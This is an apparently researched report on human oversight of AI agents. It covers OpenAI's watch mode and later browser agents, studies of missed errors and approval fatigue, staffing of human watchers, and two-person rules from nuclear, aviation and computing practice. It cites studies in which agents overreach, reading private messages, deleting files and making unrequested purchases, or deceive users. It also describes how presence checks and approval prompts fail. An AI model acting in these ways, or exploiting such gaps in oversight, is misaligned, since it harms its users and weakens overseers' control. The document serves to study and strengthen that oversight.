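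Alternatively, Atlas may have checked only whether the tab was active within the browser. Switching from Atlas to a spreadsheet doesn't change the browser's active tab, so the bank's page could still count as active. This wouldn't explain the lack of a warning if Willison is right that watch mode never started. To tell the explanations apart, a tester would need to use a site known to trigger the warning, switching tabs in one run and applications in another.

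This was one person's quick trial on the browser's second day, so it can't establish how often watch mode failed, but it does show that users couldn't rely on the announcement. A user who trusted it might have left the agent unattended on her bank's website, expecting it to stop.

Willison thought the idea was reasonable in theory but wanted to see it working before he counted it as a meaningful protection. He also objected to making users responsible for security decisions, which he called an unfair burden for almost anyone. On this view, even a watch mode that always came on would ask too much of users, because watching does little to help someone who doesn't know what a prompt injection looks like. Stuckey described prompt injection as an unsolved security problem and presented watch mode as one of several overlapping measures.

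### Watch mode doesn't stop screenshots

Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking screenshots in watch mode. OpenAI says something similar about a different feature, takeover, in which the user controls the browser. It wrote in Operator's launch announcement that Operator doesn't collect or screenshot what the user types during takeover, such as a password. OpenAI's later help page for ChatGPT agent says the same.

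The claim is also unlikely because these agents choose each click by looking at a screenshot. An agent that stopped taking screenshots at the bank's login page couldn't find the payment form. During a takeover, the agent doesn't need to see the page because the user is operating the browser.

In watch mode, the agent's screenshots stayed in the user's conversation history until she deleted the chat, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A user who believed that watch mode protected her privacy might let the agent open her bank statement and reveal more than she meant to. To keep a password or card number out of the screenshots, she had to take control and type it herself.

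### What OpenAI's products require now

Documentation for watch mode stayed online after some of the products that used it were discontinued. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still said that the agent would pause to ensure the user was watching. OpenAI began to wind Atlas down a month later, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August as the day Atlas would stop working. By September, the help page for ChatGPT agent opened with a notice that the product was no longer available, but the old text further down still listed watch mode among its safeguards. A reader who skipped the notice could think watch mode was still in use.

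OpenAI now directs people with longer tasks to ChatGPT Work, which can use a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says a task can continue after users leave the conversation, close their computer or turn off their phone. The task pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. This reverses the default under watch mode, where the agent paused when the user left.

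When the cloud browser was new, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to visit only public websites that didn't require them to sign in or pay. By late November, OpenAI had extended unattended work to the kind of logged-in account that once triggered watch mode. The guide's examples included signing in to a utility account to compare plans and reconciling invoices in accounting software.

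Suppose the woman with the electricity bill tries the cloud browser and her bank accepts it (according to the guide, some websites restrict automated visitors). She starts the task on her phone and puts the phone away. ChatGPT asks permission to use the bank's site, then pauses for her to sign in through a secure form that hides her password from the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing, which gives her some protection against a fake copy of the site. The agent then works alone until it is ready to pay and asks her to confirm.

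Next month the agent may prompt her less often, because ChatGPT keeps her signed in until the session expires and she can permanently allow the bank's site. If she has done so and the session is still valid, the only prompt could be the request to confirm the payment. The guide advises users to stop a task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, but she can do that only if she is watching.

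The ChatGPT desktop app makes watching easier without requiring it. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user can follow and annotate the page in the app's built-in browser. Some websites also offer "site tools", functions that the agent can call directly instead of clicking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* requires confirmation before purchases, deletions, messages and changes to account permissions. Before the agent sends sensitive information, it also has to explain what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the task. These tools work only while the web page is open, but nobody has to be looking at it.

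Some of OpenAI's guides still advise users to be present. The instructions for letting Codex operate a Mac tell users to stay present for settings that involve accounts, security, payments or credentials, and to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they can approve each step. The same page also suggests running a task in the background while the user works elsewhere. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises against sending highly sensitive data through the browser unless the user is there to review each prompt. Neither guide describes a mechanism for checking that the user is present. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (May 2026) reported that users could send Codex a task for a locked Mac from their phones.

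Some sites could still trigger watch mode even if a guide doesn't mention it. But a general requirement to watch would contradict what OpenAI says about the cloud browser, and users couldn't follow such a rule without knowing about it. A user should therefore assume that the agent will continue when she isn't watching.

The ChatGPT agent card had described watch mode as a measure "at launch" that OpenAI might revisit as it improved other safeguards and learned from use. OpenAI doesn't say in these documents what it learned. The newer products have more checks at the sign-in page and before the agent sends sensitive data, so OpenAI may have decided that watching added too little. It may also have wanted to sell an agent that works while the user does something else, which is hard if the user has to stay at the screen.

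### Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome

Auto browse, Google's agent in the Chrome browser, relies mainly on approval and takeover. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and starts the task. An icon marks the tab where the agent is working, and she gets a notification when she needs to step in. This suggests that she doesn't have to watch the tab throughout.

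Google's list of safeguards separates the steps a user may have to perform from those she only has to confirm. Google says Gemini may ask her to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes her data, submits a web form or schedules an event. *The new era of browsing*, Google's post announcing auto browse, gives purchases and social media posts as examples of actions that may need either kind of check.

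Under the same list, the agent asks for confirmation before it accesses a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. OpenAI used a very similar trigger for watch mode, but there the user had to stay once the agent reached a bank's site. With auto browse, the user confirms access and could then leave until the agent asks her to complete a payment.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three approval modes that users can choose from. In the manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In the automatic mode, Claude checks each action for signs of trouble such as prompt injection, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it needs to. In the third mode, Claude acts without approval or automatic checks. The automatic mode is the default when the browser's side panel runs as a Claude Cowork session.

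In every mode, Claude must not make purchases or financial transactions, create accounts or permanently delete files and messages, and it needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic advises the user to "stay close" or switch to the manual mode for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in her name. As with Codex, the guide doesn't describe any check that she does so.

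The products would treat the electricity bill quite differently:

| Product | When the agent reaches the bank | When it is time to pay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025, withdrawn) | Watch mode pauses it if the user leaves | It should refuse a bank transfer, and ask before a purchase |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | It asks permission for a new site, then can work unattended | It asks for confirmation |
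| Gemini in Chrome | It aims to ask for confirmation before entering | It may ask the user to complete the payment |
| Claude in Chrome | Depends on the mode, though some sites require approval for every action | It is not allowed to pay |

Claude's manual mode comes closest to requiring the user to be present. In the Cowork side panel, Claude asks for approval before each action, so it soon has to wait if the user is away. If she chooses "Allow all for this website", most of the requests stop and she can leave. Even if she answers every request, she doesn't have to watch between them, and nothing makes her look at the page before she clicks "Allow".

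## What people watching an agent notice, and what watching costs

Requiring a person to watch an agent is useful only if that person notices its mistakes. In experiments so far, people notice some mistakes but miss many, and they often feel confident about the ones they miss.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The experiment most like watch mode concerned dark patterns, page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on these sites alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

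They supervised by watching a recording of Operator doing the task. They could pause it, let it play to signal approval, or skip to signal disagreement. Because it was a recording, they couldn't take over the page and fix something themselves.

Participants avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent, on average across the 16 sites. Tang and colleagues' table shows that supervision improved the result in ten tasks, made no difference in four and worsened it in two, although they write that it helped in 14. Only about 11 people attempted each task in each condition, so one person's outcome changes a task's result by roughly nine percentage points.

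Operator probably deserves much of the credit for the improvement. When the researchers ran it on the same sites with nobody watching, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 about 98% of the time. They did much worse on the five where the agent had needed an answer:

| What the website did | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
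|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected a setting that shared data | 33% | 80% |
| Worded a consent box confusingly | 46% | 82% |
| Pressed the user to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Made an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% |

On these five sites, supervisors avoided the trick more often than people working alone (54% versus 33% on average), but they still fell for it nearly half the time. The experiment didn't test Operator continuing without an answer from its supervisor, so it doesn't measure how much a supervisor adds to the agent.

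When supervision did help, it was often because participants stopped the task after the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, rather than because they recognised the manipulation. They were slightly less aware of dark patterns when supervising than when working alone, and reported noticing nothing in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Many looked only at whatever the agent was using. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the products on a shopping page.

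The screen layout made this worse by showing the agent's written plan beside the live page. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Similarly, someone watching an agent pay her electricity bill could follow the amount being entered and miss that the agent left a box ticked that sets up a monthly payment.

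### Errors that look like finished work

A dark pattern is at least visible on the page. Many of an agent's own errors look exactly like a job done properly.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an experimental browsing agent that lets the user watch a live view, edit the plan, approve consequential actions and take over. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings on aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items,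 although the cart held only two.

Better displays may not solve this. In the third study, a new group of 12 used an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.18), which is too small to mean much with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. They often explained these misses by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a tidy account of the work can apparently reassure people about an answer they haven't checked.

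The clearest figures on missed errors come from programming, where researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a written requirement in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed (39%).

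Most of the people who missed a defect had no idea. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, while those who succeeded had spent 10.8 minutes. (Part of that gap must be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.)

When participants fixed a silent defect, they had spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading and thinking. A presence rule that treats thirty seconds without keyboard or mouse activity as absence could therefore pause the agent for the users who are paying the most attention.

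More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed, and the success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. The feedback may have helped, but practice could explain some of the rise.

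Expertise doesn't always help people notice an agent's failures. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether users notice when an agent deceives them. In two scenarios involving code, IT professionals noticed the risk 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for general users. The paper attributes this to experts judging what the agent produces but taking for granted how it operates. An accountant watching the electricity payment might catch a wrong tax rate but never check the web address.

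### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is what happens when an agent asks so many questions that the user starts clicking "yes" without reading them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. One interviewee complained that constant approvals defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

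Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure cited in the same paper. That isn't proof of carelessness, because a good coding agent mostly asks to do things its user wants. Following the same people over time is more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) did this with reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The requests weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

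This looks like habituation, but reviewers might instead have learned, correctly, that certain agents write sound code. Ruling that out would require checking whether the later approvals let through more defects. The trend also varied between reviewers, about 65% of whom became more approving as they gained experience.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions covering email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

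People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. However, 30 of 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, so not every approval was a mistake. Without that item, they blocked 68%. But about a third let the agent read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. This was a simulation, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

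Yan also had a second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison.

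People switch off prompts that become too frequent or too hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some reports had both problems.

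### Why attention falls when failures are rare

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, fades quickly. In Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s, people watched a pointer for up to two hours and reported whenever it made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour, although the task was simple and they had nothing else to do.

Watching a reliable machine also leads to automation complacency, in which people monitor less closely because the machine has nearly always been right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an older idea, the "irony of automation", to agents: the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. The person also gets less practice at the work, so over many sessions she loses some of the skill she would need to spot a mistake. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake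 and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that his coding skills were "getting rusty".

It can also be sensible to stop watching. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 200 actions and a user needs 20 seconds to check each action. On average, she has to check for 67 minutes for each mistake she could find. If a better agent makes one serious mistake in every 2,000 actions, she has to check for more than 11 hours. Each mistake is just as bad as before, so an hour of checking is worth a tenth as much.

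A better agent can make the user safer even if the person watching it becomes complacent. Suppose one agent makes 50 serious mistakes in 10,000 actions, and a watcher catches 60% of them, missing 20. A better agent makes only five in the same number of actions. If the watcher gets bored and catches only 20% of those, she misses four. The user is safer overall, but the presence rule now prevents one mistake instead of 30 and takes as much time as before.

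Visible failures make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and overall, participants fixed nearly the same share of silent defects before and after the obvious failure (39% and 40%). Still, the pattern fits what several people said in the interviews, that an error had made them start checking again.

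In a related practice, airports insert false images of weapons into luggage X-rays so that screeners regularly have something to find. A company could do the same for people who watch agents, for example by showing them a fake payment to a suspicious account and making sure the harness never sends it. But if one uneventful task is enough to lose the effect, the company would need many fake payments, and watchers would spend much of their time on them.

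### The comparison with driving

The closest everyday case of compulsory watching is supervising a car that steers and brakes by itself while the driver remains responsible for it. The car typically checks for a hand on the wheel or monitors the driver's face with a camera, and sounds a warning if the driver seems inattentive. The warning may not restore attention, because a driver can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor by nudging the wheel without looking up.

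Even people paid to watch can stop watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had a working brake, and her whole job was to monitor the road and the car, but she had been looking at her phone. US crash investigators named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators.

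Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent can usually stop when the person watching looks away, pausing between two clicks and leaving the form as it is, so a lapse in attention need not be dangerous if the software detects it.

In other ways the agent's user has a harder job than a driver. A pedestrian in the road is an obvious reason to brake, and most drivers have years of practice at seeing one, whereas a changed account number looks like any other account number. The driver also has to be in the car anyway, so watching the road takes little extra time. Watching an agent takes time its user had hoped to save. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they worked on other things.

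### Keeping presence short

These findings count most against a rule that makes someone watch for hours. Supporters of requiring presence can reply that people should have to watch only briefly, during the sensitive steps, and that the agent should alert them when those steps begin. A user who would lose focus during a forty-minute task might well concentrate for the two minutes the agent spends on her bank's payment page.

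People already ration their attention in this way. In the practitioner survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 70% said they oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they watched agents in real time but also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the result. The dark-patterns experiment is also mildly encouraging, because participants almost always examined the agent's work when the agent explicitly asked them to, such as before placing an order.

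None of these experiments compares a short, announced spell of watching with continuous watching. The closest comparison is a third group in Yan's study, for whom a model reviewed each action first. The model let eight routine actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. Overreach therefore made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the people who had to approve every action. This group also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Yet they approved 46% of the overreach, while the people who saw every action approved 40%.

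So selecting the right moments saved people effort but didn't make them better judges. One possible reason is that the prompts described each action in neutral terms, so users didn't learn that a model had found the action questionable, or why. An announcement might work better if it included what to look for. For example, instead of "Please watch this page," which users can obey without learning anything, it could read "This supplier's account number has changed since last month," so that they have a specific fact to check.

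Another option is for the user to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the agent can't influence it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this pre-commitment. For the electricity bill, she could type "£143" at the start, and the software could compare her figure with the one in the payment form. This would catch an extra digit even if she weren't watching, but it wouldn't catch a wrong account number if she didn't know the right one.

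In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of confirming everything at the end. This preference is reasonable because an early error can spread through the rest of a task and force a restart, but it doesn't show whether people catch errors at those checkpoints. A proper test of short presence would give three groups the same agent with the same planted errors. One group would watch throughout, one would watch only during announced steps, and one would only approve. The test would need to last for days, with long runs of correct work between the errors, because people don't have time to become complacent in a one-hour session.

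Watching the announced steps more closely can't help with anything that goes wrong before them, such as the agent picking up a forged invoice in the user's inbox.

### How many watchers a company needs

Watching only the sensitive episodes takes little time for one person with one agent. If the agent has a sensitive episode every two hours and each lasts six minutes, the person watches for an average of three minutes per hour that the agent works. The bigger nuisance is having to be available when an episode starts.

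For an organisation that runs many agents, the average number of people watching at any moment is:

watchers = agents × sensitive episodes per agent-hour × hours per episode

If 1,000 agents each have 0.5 episodes an hour and each episode lasts 0.1 hours, the company needs an average of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 people at a time. If the episodes start independently of one another, more than 50 will be in progress nearly half the time, and the company would need about 67 people on duty to cover them all 99% of the time. With fewer people, some agents have to wait.

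The calculation assumes that the watcher understands the task immediately. A user watching her own agent knows what she asked for, but an employee watching strangers' agents has to find out. If that takes three minutes per episode, the average rises from 50 watchers to 75. Because agents also work at night, filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 50 seats need 210 employees, not counting cover for holidays.

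Having one person watch several agents would cost less, but it would divide that person's attention, which already caused trouble in the experiments. On the figures above, 20 agents would have an average of one episode in progress at any time. One person could in theory handle that, but about a quarter of the time two or more agents would need attention at once.

Some deployments have far more than 1,000 agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 running at once on one of its internal platforms. If those agents needed watching as often as the ones in the example, Anthropic would need 1,500 people watching at any moment and 6,300 on the payroll. They may well need it far less, since an agent testing code in an isolated environment can do little harm. With one six-minute episode per agent every 100 hours, 30 people would be enough on average. Because staffing depends so heavily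 on the number of sensitive episodes, a company would usually save more by avoiding the need for them, for example by removing a permission the agent rarely uses, than by making its staff watch faster.

Two systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second system made it easier to tell which answers were doubtful.

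Long runs also limit how well a person can watch an agent. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person can reasonably follow ten steps, but can hardly follow an agent that works through the night. Zhu and Cai warn against using benchmark results to decide how long an agent can safely be left alone. An agent may succeed half the time on benchmark tasks that take a person several hours, but this measures how hard the tasks are. In the practitioner survey, 40% of respondents already let agents run with little active monitoring.

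When nobody can watch a whole run, software can monitor it and alert a person if something looks wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had restored a long-running model with automated monitoring. With this approach, the number of people needed depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm. Whoever responds has to work out what the agent has been doing for the past several hours before deciding whether to stop it.

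## Rules that require a second person

A second person might catch mistakes that the first person watching an agent misses. They can also object if the user herself wants something harmful. But "two-person rule" can mean several arrangements that protect against different things.

### Three rules that are easy to confuse

Suppose the couple with the joint account decide that paying the electricity bill should take both of them. They could adopt any of these rules:

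1. Two people must be present. Both sit at the screen while the agent works on the bank's site, and either can stop it.
2. Two people must approve, which is dual authorization. The agent fills in the payment, and the bank sends the money only after each of them has said yes. They can do this from different places at different times.
3. One person prepares and another checks. She sets up the payment with the agent, and he compares it with the invoice before releasing it.

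Dual authorization gives both people the same job. Under the preparer-and-checker rule, the preparer has already decided that the payment is right, so only the checker looks at it afresh.

The best choice depends on what might be wrong with her instruction. She may be mistaken, deceived, coerced or malicious.

| The user is | Two people present | Two people approve | One prepares, another checks |
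|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken (she types £1,430 for a £143 bill) | He may notice as the agent fills in the form | He may notice in the request | He should notice if he has the invoice in front of him |
| Deceived (she trusts a forged invoice) | Little help if he trusts it too | Little help if he trusts it too | Helps if he checks with the supplier instead of rereading the invoice |
| Coerced (someone is forcing her to pay) | The same person may be able to threaten both | Helps if he is elsewhere and can safely refuse | Helps if he is elsewhere and can safely refuse |
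| Malicious (she is emptying the account) | He has to recognise it and stop it in time | The money stays until he agrees | The money stays unless she can also release it |

The table assumes that the partner is trustworthy. If the woman is secretly moving money because he is dangerous, a rule that requires his approval could trap her, since dual authorization lets either person block the other.

### Nuclear weapons

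The strictest established rule covers nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls it the Two-Person Concept. Air Force units identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

Two people in a room qualify as a team only if each is certified as personally reliable, has completed the safety training, knows the safety requirements of the task and can detect a wrong act promptly. A team member who sees a wrong act must take immediate steps to stop it.

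A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with the weapon, even if they touch nothing. In a team of more than two, one member can go out of sight, for example into a lavatory, if they can't reach the weapon from there. A similar rule for AI agents, based on what the agent could do alone, would let the second person leave while the agent can only read a bill, but not once it can change a payee.

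The Air Force also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team, since each would be relying on a colleague whose reliability it hasn't finished checking. Teams may deviate from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, though war exercises don't count as emergencies.

Missile silo crews must also act jointly. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, they have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both within a short interval. The second person can therefore prevent a wrong launch by not turning her key, whereas someone who is merely present has to notice a wrong act and intervene before it is complete.

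The preparer-and-checker idea also applies to certain tamper seals. The people who install the seals can't be the ones who store and account for them, so no one person can open a component, reseal it and adjust the inventory to match.

### Dual authorization in computing

Computer security relies more on approval by two people than on their presence. NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorization in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires two authorized individuals to approve a privileged command before it runs. The control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating who gives approval to make collusion harder, and tells organizations to consider what happens when public safety calls for an immediate response.

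A separate NIST control, separation of duties, supports the preparer-and-checker rule. As worded in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it includes ensuring that security staff who administer access don't also administer the audit function. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains that such rules assume two authorized people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. That assumption is reasonable for malice but doesn't apply to mistakes, because two honest people can miss the same error.

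Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offers a recent commercial version of such a rule, called multi-party approval. AWS launched it for isolated backup vaults, where a team must approve the sharing of backups so that no one can share them alone (AWS, 2025).

An administrator who controlled the approvers' logins used to be able to reset their credentials and vote in their place, so one person could act as the whole team. AWS closed this gap in February 2026 by emailing each approver a six-digit code that they have to enter within ten minutes (AWS, 2026). The administrator of the approval system also needs the team's approval for her own requests.

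A more ordinary problem is that approvers stop responding. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test approvals that show whether each approver is still active and reachable. Even with a responsive team, multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that can't wait, according to AWS.

### Two people in the cockpit

Aviation has tested having a second person present without requiring their approval. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, alone in the cockpit after locking the captain out, deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Three days later EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant could be the second person while a pilot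 was out. The attendant didn't approve the remaining pilot's actions and couldn't fly the aircraft, but might deter that pilot and could open the door.

EASA relaxed this recommendation in July 2016 after surveying the industry. Its *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports that, in a weighted sample of 268 respondents, 165 didn't consider the measures effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. Respondents also named new risks, such as weaker security, distraction and stress for cabin crew. EASA reduced the weight of individual pilots, who had sent 86% of the 3,784 responses, and warned that the results might not be representative. The survey also measured opinions about the rule rather than what had happened in cockpits.

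Under the new recommendation, each airline assessed the risks and decided for itself. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) reproduces the text, in which the second person's main task is to open the door when the absent pilot returns. Claros remarks that cabin crew often learn this in a five-minute exercise and then forget it.

Australia's regulator, CASA, dropped its requirement for two people in the cockpit in 2018. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*, airlines had found in their risk assessments that the policy had a limited deterrent effect and did not reduce risk any further. The second person could distract the pilot or touch a switch by accident. The policy also took that person away from the cabin and made it easier for an intruder to reach the flight deck. The airlines saw some benefit in cases where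 the remaining pilot falls ill, but judged that the new risks outweighed it.

In May 2026, EASA reversed its position again. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstates having two authorized people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. The paper lists four significant events in fifteen years that involved a pilot alone in the cockpit, and the stated aim is now to keep a pilot's incapacitation from leading to loss of control. The United States, China and Japan require two people, and some European airlines have adopted the policy voluntarily. EASA believes their experience indicates that the policy hasn't created risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation isn't mandatory, and national authorities can accept an alternative if an airline documents that it is equally safe.

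The two regulators weighed much the same risks, a sick pilot behind a locked cockpit door and an extra person in a small space, but reached opposite conclusions. Four events are too few to show which regulator was right.

The lesson for agents is that the second person's job should match their abilities. A flight attendant might not recognise a deliberate wrong input until it was too late, so she would probably fail the Air Force's requirement to detect a wrong act promptly. But she can see that a pilot has collapsed and open the door for the other pilot. EASA's current recommendation suits these abilities. She operates the door, knows when and how to raise the alarm, and trains to respond to "obvious" incapacitation. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand an agent's work could pause it when the user disappears and call a colleague who does, but their presence wouldn't show that the agent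 is paying the right supplier.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose Ana and Ben both review an agent's proposed actions, and each misses 20% of the bad ones. How many get past both of them depends on whether they miss the same ones:

P(both miss) = P(Ana misses) × P(Ben misses | Ana misses)

If Ana and Ben each miss 20% of bad actions, Ana alone would let through 200 out of 1,000. If their misses are independent, Ben would miss 20% of those 200, so 40 would get through. If he misses 60% of what she missed, 120 would get through. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study of people reviewing agents.

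Testing Ana and Ben separately wouldn't reveal the difference. When their errors overlap, Ben misses 120 of the 200 bad actions that Ana missed. If he also misses 80 of the 800 that she caught, his total is 200 in 1,000, the same 20% as before. To find the overlap, a company has to give both the same bad actions and count how many neither catches.

Two reviewers can make the same mistake because they read the same summary. If the agent writes "Pay Brightwell Cleaning £4,200 for October" and leaves out the new account number, neither Ana nor Ben can object to the number. They can also make the same mistake because one defers to the other. If Ana is the finance director and Ben can see that she has approved the payment, he may assume she knows something he doesn't.

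Two reviewers may also read less carefully because each relies on the other to catch mistakes. If this raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 45%, then even if their misses are still independent, 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of bad actions get through, which is about the same as with one careful reviewer.

Reviewers would defer to each other less if neither saw the other's decision until both had answered. Giving them different evidence would do more to keep them from relying on the same summary. For example, Ana could compare the payment with the purchase order while Ben calls the supplier on a number the company already had.

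Illnesses in two pilots are nearly independent, because one pilot's heart attack doesn't make the other's much more likely. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, says that the standard approach to incapacitation risk assumes a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. That pilot can take over the controls and has trained to do so. Having Ben as well as Ana reduces the risk by a factor of five at best if they are independent, and by much less if they read the same sentence.

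Requiring a second reviewer also blocks more good actions. If Ana and Ben each independently reject 5% of good actions and either can veto, nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²) are blocked.

### Whether the user and the agent count as two parties

When an agent prepares a payment and its user approves it, have two parties been involved? Companies give different answers.

Many projects on GitHub require somebody to approve a pull request before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when a user assigns the work to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, her own approval generally won't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. During an earlier preview, GitHub stopped users from approving pull requests at all if they had assigned the task to Copilot, according to its *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

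Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses require approval for actions such as refunds and payouts. *Set up two-party approvals* explains that users can't approve their own requests. However, agents connect through specially tagged keys, and Stripe considers such a key "an independent actor" from the account's administrator. Someone who runs a business alone can therefore approve her own agent's request.

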